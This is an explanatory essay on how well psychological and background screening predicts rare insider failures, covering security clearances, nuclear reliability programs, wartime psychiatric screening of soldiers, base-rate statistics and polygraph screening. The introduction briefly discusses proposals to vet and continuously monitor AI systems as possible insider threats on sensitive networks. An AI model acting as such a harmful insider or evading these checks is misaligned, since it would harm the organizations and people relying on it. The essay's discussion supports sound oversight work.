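# Predictive validity of psychological and behavioral screening for rare insider failures

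## Screening, insiders and the measures of a good test

Personnel screening means testing or investigating everyone in a group to identify those who seem likely to fail. Armed forces, intelligence agencies, nuclear weapons programs and airlines screen people before trusting them, and many keep checking them afterwards. Most of the failures these employers hope to prevent are rare. Very few people with access to secrets sell them, and very few pilots crash an aircraft on purpose. Whether screening can predict such events is an empirical question that armies have faced since the First World War.

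An insider is a person with authorized access to an organization's people, places, information or weapons. Every cleared analyst and missile crew member is an insider in this sense, and the word implies no wrongdoing. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach about AI, uses the word more narrowly, for someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The official US definition of insider threat, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), includes harm that a person does "wittingly or unwittingly", so it covers a clerk who carelessly loses a file as well as a spy. Insider failure is a narrower term than insider threat, and means serious harm that an insider does through espionage, sabotage, violence or breakdown on duty.

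These failures vary widely. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, passed secrets to Moscow on and off for about two decades. Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, locked the city out of parts of its own computer network. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, shot thirteen people dead at Fort Hood in 2009, and in 2015 the Germanwings co-pilot Andreas Lubitz flew a full airliner into a mountainside. The four men shared little beyond authorized access, so there is not much reason to expect that one test would have identified them all.

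According to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders who did harm turned to it after joining, and infiltration by someone already hostile is less common. A check at hiring therefore has to predict a change that usually hasn't begun. For this reason, they separate "pre-trust" measures, such as vetting before employment, from "in-trust" measures, such as monitoring people who already have access.

The question now also applies to artificial intelligence, because governments have begun to give AI systems access that only cleared people used to have. Pistillo and colleagues propose adapting clearance guidelines and continuous vetting to AI models on sensitive government networks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends performance tests under realistic conditions for AI in nuclear command systems. Under these proposals, approval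 would rest largely on observed behavior, as it does for people.

### How the United States grants a security clearance

A security clearance is an official decision that a person may have access to classified information. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, for decades Standard Form 86, about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators compare the answers with police, credit and employment records and, for higher levels of clearance, interview the applicant and people who know them. An official called an adjudicator then weighs the file. Adjudicators work from the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), a directive that the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent and that applies across the executive branch. Of its 13 headings, several concern loyalty and outside ties (allegiance, foreign influence,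 foreign preference, outside activities), and others concern conduct (personal, criminal and sexual), money, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions. The remaining two cover how a person has handled protected information and used computer systems. Each heading lists conditions that may disqualify an applicant and conditions that may offset them. For example, a brief association with an extremist group counts for less if it came from curiosity and ended long ago.

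The adjudicator must consider the "whole person" rather than score these headings by a formula. This means taking in all reliable information, favorable and unfavorable, and weighing each piece of conduct by such factors as its seriousness, how recent it was, the person's age at the time and the chance that it will happen again. One serious problem or a pattern of smaller ones can be enough for a refusal. Mental health counseling cannot by itself count against anyone. The adjudicator must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security. On allegiance, the first heading, the directive states that "there is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators."

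The guidelines began as an attempt to standardize such decisions. PERSEREC, a Defense Department research center that opened in 1986 after the discovery of the Walker spy ring in the Navy, drafted the first government-wide version, which the President approved in 1997. Many of the headings are intuitive, since debt or a drinking problem might make a person vulnerable to pressure. Researchers have needed data to determine whether they predict later violations.

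### What a reliability program adds

A reliability program places extra and continuing checks on people with nuclear, biological or similar duties. The US armed forces run one for nuclear weapons, the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), which covered 12,000 airmen in 2012, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked*. The checks start with a security clearance. The Department of Defense manual that governs the program, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), requires people in "critical" positions, such as missile crews, to be eligible for Top Secret information. People in "controlled" positions, who may handle or move a weapon but lack the technical knowledge to misuse it in the same way, need eligibility for Secret. Medical staff then review the candidate's health records, and drug testing is mandatory. A designated certifying official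 reads the personnel file, interviews the candidate in person and judges whether the candidate is dependable, emotionally stable and of sound judgment, and has "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty".

The checks continue as long as the person holds the post. The certifying official must observe each member often, and members must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. Members undergo a new background investigation every five years, and holders of certain command-and-control posts face random polygraph examinations. If a concern arises, the official can suspend the person from nuclear duties for three months, and extend the suspension up to a year, without starting removal. Removal, which the manual calls decertification, needs a second official's approval.

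Under the manual, the official may grant an interim certificate to a candidate whose investigation is incomplete, but two people with interim certificates may never form a two-person team. This rule gives some protection even if nobody can tell which of the two is unreliable, so the manual's safeguards do not depend on prediction alone.

The Department of Energy, whose laboratories and plants build and maintain the warheads, runs a counterpart called the *Human Reliability Program*. Its stated aim is to identify people whose judgment and reliability may be impaired by illness, personality disorder, alcohol or drugs. Certifying officials mostly judge from recent observation whether someone is fit for duty now. A clearance has a somewhat different purpose, because the adjudicator has to forecast a person's loyalty and discretion, possibly for years ahead. A program could therefore assess current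 fitness well and still be of no help in finding a spy.

### Measuring a forecast

Predictive validity is how well a measure taken now forecasts an outcome observed later. The criterion is the outcome a screen is supposed to predict, and researchers check the screen against it. A usable criterion names both an event and a period, such as "will lose the clearance for cause within five years". "Will be untrustworthy" is not usable because nobody can count it. Losing a clearance and committing espionage are also different criteria, and a screen may forecast one but not the other.

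Espionage is also an awkward criterion because an undetected spy appears in the records as a loyal employee, and the screen is wrongly counted as having passed a good candidate. Martin and Mercer warn that organizations tend to underestimate insider activity in this way, by treating a lack of evidence for it as evidence that it isn't happening.

The remaining measures are easiest to learn from an example. Suppose an employer screens 1,000 recruits, hires all of them regardless of the result, and finds that 100 fail within five years. The numbers are imaginary, and the failure rate is far higher than in any real security program.

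| | Will fail | Will not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the screen | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of the whole group that will fail within the stated period. Here it is 100 out of 1,000, or 10 percent. It would be the same if the employer had no screen.

*Sensitivity* is the share of people the screen flags among those who will fail. Here it flags 80 out of 100, or 80 percent, and misses the other 20. The *false positive rate* is the share it flags among those who will not fail, which here is 90 out of 900, or 10 percent.

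*Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who would fail. The screen flagged 170 people and 80 of them failed, which gives 47 percent. A manager deciding about a flagged recruit needs this figure. It is easy to confuse with sensitivity because both fractions have the same numerator, but sensitivity divides those 80 people by everyone who will fail rather than by everyone flagged. So a screen that "catches 80 percent" of failures can still be wrong about more than half of the people it flags. Likewise, 53 percent of the flags in the example are mistaken, even though the false positive rate is 10 percent.

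A clean result is also informative. Of the 830 people the screen did not flag, 20 failed, so passing the screen lowers a recruit's estimated chance of failure from 10 percent to about 2.4 percent.

Positive predictive value depends on the base rate as well as the screen, and it falls steeply when failure is rare, even if sensitivity and the false positive rate do not change.

Many screens produce a score, and whoever uses them must choose a *threshold*, the score at which a person is flagged. Suppose the employer in the example raises the threshold. The screen might then flag 60 of the 100 recruits who will fail and 27 of the 900 who will not. Positive predictive value rises to 69 percent, but the screen misses 40 of the future failures. If the employer lowers the threshold instead, the screen might flag 95 of the 100 and 270 of the 900, and positive predictive value drops to 26 percent.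 Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Only a better test, or better information about the people, can reduce both.

Employers cannot set the threshold from statistics alone, because the choice depends on how harmful they consider each kind of error. An employer who fears a single disaster more than the loss of many good recruits will set it low. Clearance adjudicators have no numerical score, but the instruction to resolve doubt in favor of national security has a similar effect, since following it means accepting more mistaken refusals in exchange for fewer mistaken approvals. How far they do so in practice depends on how readily they find doubt in a file.

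### Correlation, identification and prevention

A study may show that a trait correlates with failure, that it identifies who will fail, or that screening reduces failures. These are separate findings, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

Correlation is the easiest to establish. Martin and Mercer report that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a habit of manipulating others) are associated with a slightly higher risk of harmful insider behavior. Such a finding can be sound and still of little use to a recruiter. Of the same 1,000 recruits, 200 might have some trait. If 30 of them fail (15 percent), compared with 70 of the other 800 (just under 9 percent), people with the trait are about 1.7 times as likely to fail. A difference of that size in a group this large is unlikely to be chance, and a researcher could fairly publish the trait as a risk factor.

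If the employer rejects everyone who has the trait, it turns away 200 people, 170 of whom would have served without trouble, and still hires 70 of the 100 who will fail. Sensitivity is 30 percent and positive predictive value is 15 percent. Identifying individuals requires much more than a difference between group averages, and the field has not yet achieved it. Martin and Mercer, one of whom used to head the British government's protective security agency, write that practitioners are still struggling to find valid and reliable predictors of emerging insider risk. A weak risk factor may still be useful, for instance in deciding whose file to review again, provided that nobody treats it as conclusive.

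A screen can also reduce failures without predicting any. One way is deterrence. If hostile applicants expect a thorough investigation, some will not apply, and employees who think they might be caught may decide against a crime. Even a polygraph that could not detect lies could deter people who believed in it. The other way is early help. A commander in the PRP can take someone off nuclear duties during medical treatment or a period of stress and put them back afterwards. A member who loses certification over alcohol can apply to return after completing treatment, a year of strict aftercare and a psychological evaluation. Clearance adjudicators must consider whether a person reported a problem voluntarily and sought help. But screening can also make failures more likely if people who fear for their careers hide an illness that they would otherwise have treated.

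Early help also makes it harder to measure how well a screening program predicts failure. Suppose a supervisor notices that a missile technician is drinking heavily, takes him off duty and gets him into treatment, and the technician then serves for twenty years without incident. His record would look the same whether the program prevented a failure or flagged a man who would never have failed, and a researcher working from personnel files would count him as a false positive. A program can therefore appear to predict poorly because it helps people effectively. Testing whether it prevents failures would require comparing failure rates in similar groups with and without the program, and where failures come years apart, even a very large comparison may contain too few of them to show a difference.

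## Psychiatric screening of soldiers since 1917

Soldiers break down far more often than cleared officials spy, so armies have had many failures to study. Employers can normally check a screen only on the people who passed it, a distortion called range restriction. But from 1944 the US Army took in many men whom its psychiatrists had earlier rejected, so their service records can be used to check the psychiatrists' predictions directly.

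### Examining the draftees

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, its Army had no standards for examining drafted men. The first rules appeared that July and gave a single, vaguely worded ground for rejection under the heading "mental" (Foster, Hellman and colleagues, 1967, *Physical Standards in World War II*). Psychologists led by Robert Yerkes gave intelligence tests to about two million draftees. The Army also briefly tried a personality questionnaire, Robert Woodworth's Personal Data Sheet (Cardona and Ritchie, *Psychological Screening of Recruits Prior to Accession in the US Military*). Examiners rejected about 2 percent of men on neuropsychiatric grounds, which covered both mental and nervous disorders.

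The First World War left the government with a large bill for veterans who had broken down. Harry Stack Sullivan, a prominent psychiatrist who became the first psychiatric adviser to the draft agency, the Selective Service System, estimated that it had reached about $946 million by the time of the next draft and was still rising. He also feared that unstable men could cause disorder in combat units. To prevent both problems, he wanted to examine every draftee and reject the vulnerable. But according to David Marlowe in *World War II*, a chapter of a RAND history, Sullivan expected interviews to catch no more than half of the men who would become psychiatric problems, and he worried most about lasting psychoses.

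A local doctor first examined each man and, if he seemed fit, sent him to an induction station, where he took an intelligence test and met a psychiatrist. Military psychiatrists were scarce, so the Army relied heavily on civilians, who each saw about 50 men in a five-hour day. Cardona and Ritchie calculate that this allowed six minutes per man, and a man with good school and work records often got only two or three. If an examiner could not decide within 15 minutes, he sent the man to a hospital for observation.

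Examiners had little agreed basis for their judgments. Under Sullivan's policies, they rejected men for any hint of anxiety and for "neuropathic traits" such as nail biting, bed-wetting and running away from home, as Glass and Jones (2005) describe in *Psychiatry in the U.S. Army*. Early in the draft, a Colonel Rowntree told Time magazine that any good psychiatrist would keep a man out of the Army if he had few friends and did not drink, smoke or pursue women. Rejection rates on psychiatric grounds differed by as much as 35-fold between stations. Rates also varied widely when the Army began to examine women. In early 1943, one regional command rejected 0.6 women per thousand for mental disease, and another rejected 30.6. The recruits cannot have differed that much between regions, so a candidate's result must have depended heavily on who examined her.

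In 1943 officials tried to give the examiners better information by introducing Form 212, a medical and social history that field agents, usually social workers, compiled from school, court, medical and other records. There were too few agents. Many forms arrived incomplete or listed only the problems in a man's life, and even the complete ones were too long to read in the time available. Officials then limited the program to men the local board already had doubts about. The psychiatrists still agreed unanimously that a working version of the program would have helped them.

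The Army also developed a questionnaire, the Neuropsychiatric Screening Adjunct, which all induction stations had adopted by the end of 1944. It had 15 questions about common neurotic symptoms and eight about psychosis and antisocial behavior. According to Cardona and Ritchie, it picked out about 80 percent of the recruits who were diagnosed with psychoneurosis, then the term for anxiety and related conditions. That sensitivity is respectable, but it was measured against diagnoses rather than breakdowns in service. The questionnaire did poorly when the Surgeon General's Office checked it against later psychiatric disability.

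### How many men the examiners rejected

Published totals of men rejected on mental or educational grounds in the Second World War range from under 1.7 million to about 2 million, mostly because they cover different groups. Marlowe gives 1,681,000 men excluded for "emotional, mental, or educational disorders or deficiencies", a little over 9 percent of the roughly 18 million examined. His figure includes men who simply lacked schooling. Glass and Jones give nearly 2 million, or 11 percent, rejected for an emotional or mental defect, but elsewhere in the same chapter they give about 1.6 million rejected for mental disease or educational deficiency. According to a newspaper report, *Mental Defects*, the director of Selective Service, Major General Hershey, told Congress in September 1945 that there had been 1,767,000 rejections for mental ailments or deficiencies.

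Percentages cause more confusion than totals because writers use different denominators. *The Problem Soldier and the Army*, an article in the American Journal of Psychiatry, reports that 12 percent of all men examined were rejected for neuropsychiatric disorders. American Heritage gives the same 12 percent as a share of the men *rejected*, which would be a much smaller number of people. Hershey's figures, which include 4.8 million rejections in all, imply that the true share of rejections was about 37 percent. None of these totals can be used as a count of the men psychiatrists expected to break down, because most of the totals also include men with low intelligence or little education.

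### The retreat of 1944

By September 1943 the Army was discharging more men than it took in, and most of those it discharged had a diagnosis of psychoneurosis. *Time* reported that draft boards were already calling up fathers, while boards and induction centers together were rejecting 46 percent of men between 18 and 38. General George C. Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, expressed alarm at the losses in a memorandum. Examiners then relaxed their standards. *Mental health screening in armed forces before the Iraq war* (Rona, Hooper and colleagues, 2006) states that screening before enlistment stopped, but interviews continued and the new questionnaire came into general use that same year.

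A War Department directive of April 1944 cited growing evidence that many men with minor psychiatric conditions or personality flaws could serve. Many induction stations re-examined men they had turned away, found more than half of them acceptable and inducted them. As a result, a large number of men whom psychiatrists had expected to fail entered the military, although nobody had planned this as an experiment.

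### What became of the rejected men

William Menninger, the Army's chief psychiatrist during the Second World War, compared screening in the two world wars. The share of men rejected on neuropsychiatric grounds rose from about 2 percent in the first war to 11 percent in the second, while the share of soldiers who broke down rose from about 2 percent to 12 percent. Writers often cite these figures as evidence that screening failed. The figures show that it did not deliver what its supporters had promised, but they can't rule out that even more soldiers would have broken down without it, because American troops fought for much longer in the second war, doctors diagnosed neurosis more readily, and the Army had a liberal policy of discharging men with neurotic symptoms.

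Records of the rejected men are better evidence. Egan and colleagues traced 2,054 men whom the services had inducted after examiners rejected them on psychiatric grounds. Of these, 82 percent served satisfactorily, compared with 94 percent of all enlisted men. The psychiatrists' judgments therefore had some predictive value, because the rejected men failed about three times as often as soldiers in general (18 percent against 6). But the judgments were a much weaker basis for decisions about individuals. About 370 of the 2,054 men failed, compared with about 120 expected among the same number of enlisted men in general. If the Army had excluded all 2,054 to avoid those 370 failures, it would have lost nearly 1,700 satisfactory soldiers.

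The 82 percent figure probably overstates how well the rejected men as a whole would have done, because a second examiner had passed each man who was taken back, and the worst cases presumably stayed home. Men who joined late in the war also had less time to fail. Even so, the men did much better than the first examiners had forecast, and other studies found similar results. Cardona and Ritchie cite a follow-up of re-examined men in which 80 percent were still serving after a year. In Aita's five-year follow-up of 304 inductees, as many as 85 percent of the doubtful men made adequate soldiers. Plesset followed 138 soldiers whom psychiatrists had thought likely to do badly, and Albert Glass led a similar study of psychiatric prediction during the Korean War. Summing up the research of that period, Rona and colleagues write that men who had been rejected or had raised doubts failed more often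 than others, but that nearly all performed satisfactorily. If the figure is 82 percent, "most" is more accurate than "nearly all".

### A strong risk factor and a poor screen

The psychiatrist Norman Brill and the statistician Gilbert Beebe started with soldiers who had received psychiatric care and examined them about five years later. They estimated that 2 percent of men who were well adjusted before service were admitted for psychiatric care, compared with 29 percent of men with a psychiatric predisposition. Predisposed men were thus more than 14 times as likely to be admitted, which makes predisposition a very strong risk factor by the usual standards of medical research.

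Yet Brill and Beebe concluded that an examination at induction could not be relied on to choose individuals. Their figures show why, once the size of each group is taken into account. Men without a significant defect at entry supplied about 35 percent of admissions for most diagnoses. With admission rates of 2 and 29 percent, this share fits an army in which about 11 percent of men are predisposed. In a force of 10,000, the numbers would be roughly these:

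| | Admitted for psychiatric care | Never admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predisposed | 319 | 781 | 1,100 |
| Well adjusted | 178 | 8,722 | 8,900 |
| Total | 497 | 9,503 | 10,000 |

If examiners recognized and rejected every predisposed man, they would prevent 319 admissions and lose 781 men who never needed care. The positive predictive value is 29 percent and the sensitivity is 64 percent, so more than a third of the admissions would still happen. The base rate here is about 5 percent, far higher than for espionage or sabotage. A trait that multiplies risk fourteenfold still makes a poor screen, because most people who have it do not fail and many failures occur in the much larger group without it.

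Brill and Beebe estimated that rejecting predisposed men would have deprived the whole Army of about a million men who served without ever entering psychiatric care. If those were the 71 percent of predisposed men who stayed well, about 1.4 million men were predisposed and roughly 400,000 of them needed treatment. The Army, already short of men, would have lost about two and a half healthy soldiers for each patient it avoided.

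Real examiners would have done worse than this, since they could not recognize every predisposed man in six minutes. *Follow-up Study of Psychoneuroses* (1951), Brill and Beebe's preliminary report on their project, found that about half of a representative sample of enlisted men with psychoneurotic disorders had had recognizable psychiatric difficulty before service. It found that the other half had been so well adjusted that no conceivable examination could have excluded them. Even these proportions may be too favorable to screening, because the researchers knew the men had later broken down, and that knowledge can make old troubles look more significant than they did at the time.

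Soldiers who needed psychiatric care could also be useful to the Army. Among the men in the sample who had been openly neurotic before they joined, 32 percent had served overseas and 30 percent left at the end of the war without needing a medical discharge. Brill and Beebe judged that soldiers who needed care had, as a group, contributed enough to justify what the Army spent on them. The case for excluding them is even weaker if the criterion is whether they served usefully rather than whether they broke down.

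### Combat and the state of the unit

Sullivan's program was based on the idea that a soldier breaks down mainly because of something he brought with him into the Army. The first large battles cast doubt on this. The Navy psychiatrist Rosner reported in 1944 that 40 percent of casualties evacuated from Guadalcanal had a disabling mental disorder, compared with 5 percent after the attack on Pearl Harbor. In Tunisia in early 1943, a poorly trained and equipped American division fought Rommel's forces at the Kasserine and Faid passes and had almost as many psychiatric casualties as killed and wounded. The Army had trusted screening so fully that it had made no plans to treat psychiatric casualties near the front. Doctors sent them to distant hospitals, and they did not return to combat.

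Two psychiatrists drew different lessons from Guadalcanal. Rosner thought the battle had shifted attention from the soldier's personality to the brutality of the fighting. Theodore Lidz, who had treated men evacuated from the Pacific, believed that all his patients had some weakness from family life before the war. But he also thought that they would have come through a shorter, less intense battle, and that many had fought heroically at first. The two men therefore disagreed more about causes than about prediction. If a hidden weakness matters only after months of air raids, malaria and waiting to die, an examiner at an induction station cannot tell which men with it will become patients.

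Wartime statistics suggest that the fighting itself played a large role in causing psychiatric casualties. In most theaters, they rose and fell with the number of wounded. Glass and Jones report an analysis of riflemen in the Mediterranean that put the average man's breaking point at 88 days of combat, counting only days on which his company had at least one casualty. The Army had adopted the slogan "Every Man Has His Breaking Point" by the end of the war.

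A soldier's risk of psychiatric breakdown also depended on his unit. Among regiments and divisions in comparable combat, psychiatric casualty rates ranged from 3 to 54 percent, according to Marlowe. The 442nd Regimental Combat Team had almost no such casualties during its campaigns in Europe, while the 43rd Division, which had poor morale and weak leadership, lost almost 10 percent of its manpower to them on New Georgia in the Pacific. In that division, the number of men evacuated from each company was directly proportional to the number of its leaders evacuated. Herbert Spiegel, a psychiatrist whom the Army sent to Tunisia to find out what kept soldiers going, concluded that they fought much more out of regard for their comrades, trust in their immediate leaders and concern for their own reputation than out of hatred of the enemy.

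The proportional losses in the 43rd Division do not prove that bad leadership caused the breakdowns, because a company's leaders and men may break down together under the same shelling. Differences in local record-keeping also weaken comparisons between units. A group of civilian psychiatrists who visited Europe late in the war found that about half of all psychiatric casualties never entered the records, because doctors close to the front had treated them and sent them back. Some units with low rates may therefore have evacuated fewer men rather than had fewer breakdowns. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer and his colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by studying units prospectively. Among units in combat of similar intensity, those with better morale and leadership had fewer stress casualties.

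Brill and Beebe found that breakdown was strongly related to both disposition and situation. Only 5 percent of the men in their sample had broken down without apparent stress. Their figures also suggest that a screen for predisposition catches a smaller share of future patients as the fighting gets harder, because more stress produces more breakdowns among the sound majority, whom the screen would pass. In 1944, a year of heavy combat, men who had shown no significant defect at entry made up half of all admissions for psychoneurosis. Examiners also could not know which battle a draftee would fight in or who his sergeant would be.

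### The case for screening

Some evidence from early in the war favored Sullivan's view. *A Review of Cases of Veterans of World War II*, an article on men discharged with neuropsychiatric diagnoses, attributed 99 percent of its cases to causes other than combat stress. According to the article, examiners could have rejected many of these men at induction if they had had proper notes on their histories. However, these were largely early discharges, and men who break down in training camp are likely to be more vulnerable than men who break down after months at the front. A screen that predicts failure in training reasonably well might therefore still be poor at predicting failure in battle.

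The Navy made the strongest claims for success. Its program began with a letter of January 2, 1941, in which its Surgeon General gave the senior medical officer at every training center a procedure to eliminate "the neuropsychiatric unfit" (Raines, Wittson and colleagues, 1954, *Psychiatric Selection for Military Service*). Navy psychiatrists screened recruits after they arrived for training. Cecil Wittson and William Hunt, who published a series of studies of the program, reasoned that if the selection worked, centers that removed more recruits should later see fewer psychiatric casualties among the rest. Hunt, Wittson and Burton (1950) tested this in *A further validation of Naval neuropsychiatric screening*, using new samples from three training centers at different periods. They found the expected inverse relation, as earlier studies had, but urged caution in interpreting it.

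The finding is some evidence that the psychiatrists could identify men at higher risk, because removing recruits at random would not have lowered the casualty rate among those who remained. But with only three centers, differences in the recruits they received or in where those recruits were posted could have produced the same pattern. A more basic limitation is that the method counts casualties only among the men who stayed, so it cannot show how many of the men sent home would have served well.

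In a later Navy study, Plag and Arthur (1965) supplied that missing number by following 134 recruits whom psychiatrists considered unsuitable but the Navy deliberately kept, trained and sent to the fleet. After two years, 72 percent were still on active duty and functioning, compared with 86 percent of a control group matched for age, aptitude and education. Discharging all 134 would have prevented about 38 failures, roughly half of which would have occurred in any similar group, but the Navy would have lost 96 working sailors. The sample was small, but few studies of any screen have kept rejected candidates on purpose, and the result resembles that of the Army's accidental experiment. After reviewing the research, Arthur later concluded that mass screening would eliminate nine men who would have succeeded for every one who would have failed. Glass and Jones accept that such a loss may be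 justified where training is expensive or the risks are high, as with pilots and nuclear technicians.

Screening was most useful for men who were already gravely ill. Postwar reviews agreed that it had kept out men with overt psychosis, severe neurosis or marked intellectual disability, and even Brill and Beebe, who otherwise thought little of it, accepted this. In these cases the examiner was diagnosing an existing condition rather than predicting a future one. Screening did not identify men whose psychoses had yet to appear. Cardona and Ritchie describe a follow-up of hospitalized soldiers that reviewed their induction worksheets. Many men discharged with psychoneurosis had shown signs of it at the induction station, but those who developed schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, the illnesses that had worried Sullivan most, consistently had not.

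After the war the US services merged the psychiatric examination into the general medical one and used it to exclude only gross disability. They still wanted to predict which recruits would leave early, and found that the best single predictor was a high school diploma. Personality questionnaires improved prediction somewhat, but not enough to decide individual cases. When Army researchers gave one, the Assessment of Individual Motivation, to more than 25,000 soldiers in 1998 and 1999, 22 percent of trainees scoring in the lowest tenth dropped out, against a comparison rate of 6 percent. Egan and colleagues had found a difference about as large half a century earlier, and again roughly four out of five of the people flagged as risky stayed.

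### Questionnaires before Iraq

The Iraq war gave British researchers an unusual chance to test modern questionnaires, because a random sample of the armed forces had filled them in during 2002, before preparations for the invasion began. The questionnaires covered post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), general distress, physical symptoms and overall health, and some people also answered questions on drinking. Rona and colleagues approached 2,820 of these people again between 2004 and 2006, and 1,885 replied. Nobody had used the first answers to keep anyone from deploying, so the researchers could compare them with later health across the whole group, without the distortion that affects most studies of screening.

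The PTSD questionnaire had a false positive rate of only about 2 percent, and people who later had PTSD were 13 times as likely to have scored above its threshold in 2002 as people who did not. But it flagged only 45 people, 12 of whom had PTSD at follow-up, for a positive predictive value of 27 percent. It missed another 39 people who had PTSD at follow-up, so its sensitivity was 24 percent. Among the 669 respondents who went to Iraq, it had flagged just one of the 14 who later had PTSD. Fourteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, but there is no sign that the questionnaire worked better for those who went to war.

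Screening for more common problems produced a different mix of errors. The questionnaire on general distress flagged a fifth of respondents. Of those, 39 percent were in distress at follow-up, and the questionnaire missed 58 percent of later cases. An armed force that acted on these results would have held back one person in five and still deployed most of the people who later developed distress. Screening might perform worse in practice, because these respondents had been promised confidentiality and so had less reason to hide symptoms.

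Rona and colleagues advised against screening but said the balance could change if PTSD became much more common. They cite a rate of 18 percent in the US Army in Iraq, compared with 4 percent among British forces. At the higher rate, roughly three-quarters of the people flagged by a questionnaire with the same sensitivity and false positive rate would go on to develop PTSD. The questionnaire would still miss three-quarters of the people who developed it, many of whom will have been well when they answered, before the event that made them ill.

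The US Army has tried combining screening with treatment. Warner and colleagues (2011) found that brigades that screened soldiers before deployment to Iraq, and arranged care there for those who needed it, had fewer psychiatric problems during the deployment than brigades that did not. This result is more encouraging than any from the world wars. But the Army did not assign the brigades at random, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of identifying the right soldiers from the effect of caring for them.

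## The arithmetic of rare events, 1955 to 2003

By Brill and Beebe's figures, about one soldier in twenty needed psychiatric care, and even at that rate a strong risk factor made a poor screen. Espionage is far rarer. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, explained why rarity alone can make a test useless. They argued that a psychological test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. If 95 percent of recruits will never need care, an examiner who accepts everyone is right 95 percent of the time, and a test that separates the two groups fairly well can still be right less often.

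In a force of 10,000 soldiers like Brill and Beebe's, for example, accepting everyone would have led to 497 mistakes, one for each man who later needed psychiatric care. Rejecting every predisposed man would have led to 959 mistakes, nearly twice as many, because the army would have turned away 781 healthy men and still accepted 178 who later needed care.

### Bayes' theorem and the value of a flag

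The general rule needs three quantities. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. In a group of *N* people, *bN* will fail, and the screen flags *sbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* will not fail, and the screen flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the positive predictive value (PPV), and *N* cancels out:

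PPV = *sb* / [*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

This is a case of Bayes' theorem, P(F | +) = P(+ | F) × P(F) / P(+), where F means that a person will fail, + means that the screen flags that person, P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". P(F | +) is the positive predictive value, P(+ | F) is *s*, P(F) is *b*, and P(+) is the share of the whole group that the screen flags.

Meehl and Rosen's condition follows from the formula. When failure is the less common outcome, acting on a flag improves on accepting everyone only if correct flags outnumber mistaken ones, which means that *sb* must be larger than *f*(1 − *b*). Rearranged, the condition is:

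*b* / (1 − *b*) > *f* / *s*

In words, the odds of failure in the group must exceed the ratio of the false positive rate to the sensitivity. This is the same as requiring a positive predictive value above 50 percent.

According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, a later article on the same error, Meehl and Rosen noticed that their colleagues tended to treat a test's sensitivity as its predictive value. The two are equal only if the screen flags exactly as many people as will fail, and when failure is rare, most screens flag many more.

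Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent, which would be very good for any psychological measure. An employer gives it to a million people:

| Base rate | Will fail | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 50,000 | 0.0018% |

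The test has the same error rates in every row, so a flag always multiplies the odds of failure by *s*/*f*, which is 18 here. That raises odds of one in a million to only 18 in a million. By Meehl and Rosen's condition, this test improves on accepting everyone only if more than one person in 19 will fail. For a flag to be right half the time at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.09 percent. At a base rate of 1 in a million, the rate would have to be below one in a million.

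The condition counts every mistake equally, but an employer may reasonably consider missing a saboteur much worse than rejecting a sound employee. A flag can then justify rejection even when it is probably wrong. At the table's base rate of 1 in 1,000, the employer rejects about 55 sound people for each future failure it catches, so one failure must do more than 55 times as much harm as one mistaken rejection for rejection to be justified. At 1 in a million, it must do more than 55,000 times as much. A failure involving a nuclear weapon may well be that harmful, but the employer would still have to do without 5 percent of its workforce.

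### Why the Department of Energy asked about the polygraph

In the late 1990s, the Department of Energy faced this problem at its nuclear weapons laboratories. The government was investigating Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, for espionage, and experts had disagreed about how to read a polygraph test the Department ordered for him in 1998. In August 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003), the Department proposed extending its polygraph program to employees and applicants in positions with access to its most sensitive information. That October, Congress made the testing mandatory and raised the number of people covered to 13,000. The Department asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the evidence. The Council published its review as *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003).

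A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance while a person answers yes-or-no questions. In the version the Department used, the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, the examiner compares reactions to questions about spying with reactions to comparison questions, which are meant to provoke some response even in honest people. A stronger reaction to the questions about spying suggests deception, but fear of a false accusation can produce the same reaction.

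In a criminal case, the examiner can ask about a particular event, such as whether the suspect robbed a certain bank. A screening examiner has no specific event to ask about, so the questions must be general, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person. One employee may react because he remembers carrying a badly wrapped report down a corridor, while another who did the same thing may not react because it doesn't worry him.

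The National Research Council also found that no agency had a clear and stable criterion for judging its own tests. Among the first 2,000 people the Department tested, 85 showed significant reactions, and examiners cleared all of them after they admitted minor infractions. Some officials took this as proof of accuracy. If the test was meant to find spies, all 85 were false positives, unless one of them was hiding something worse. If it was meant to find any infraction at all, it had probably missed a great many, since officials said that almost everyone with a clearance had committed at least one. The admissions could support a claim of accuracy only if examiners had questioned the people who passed as hard as they questioned those 85.

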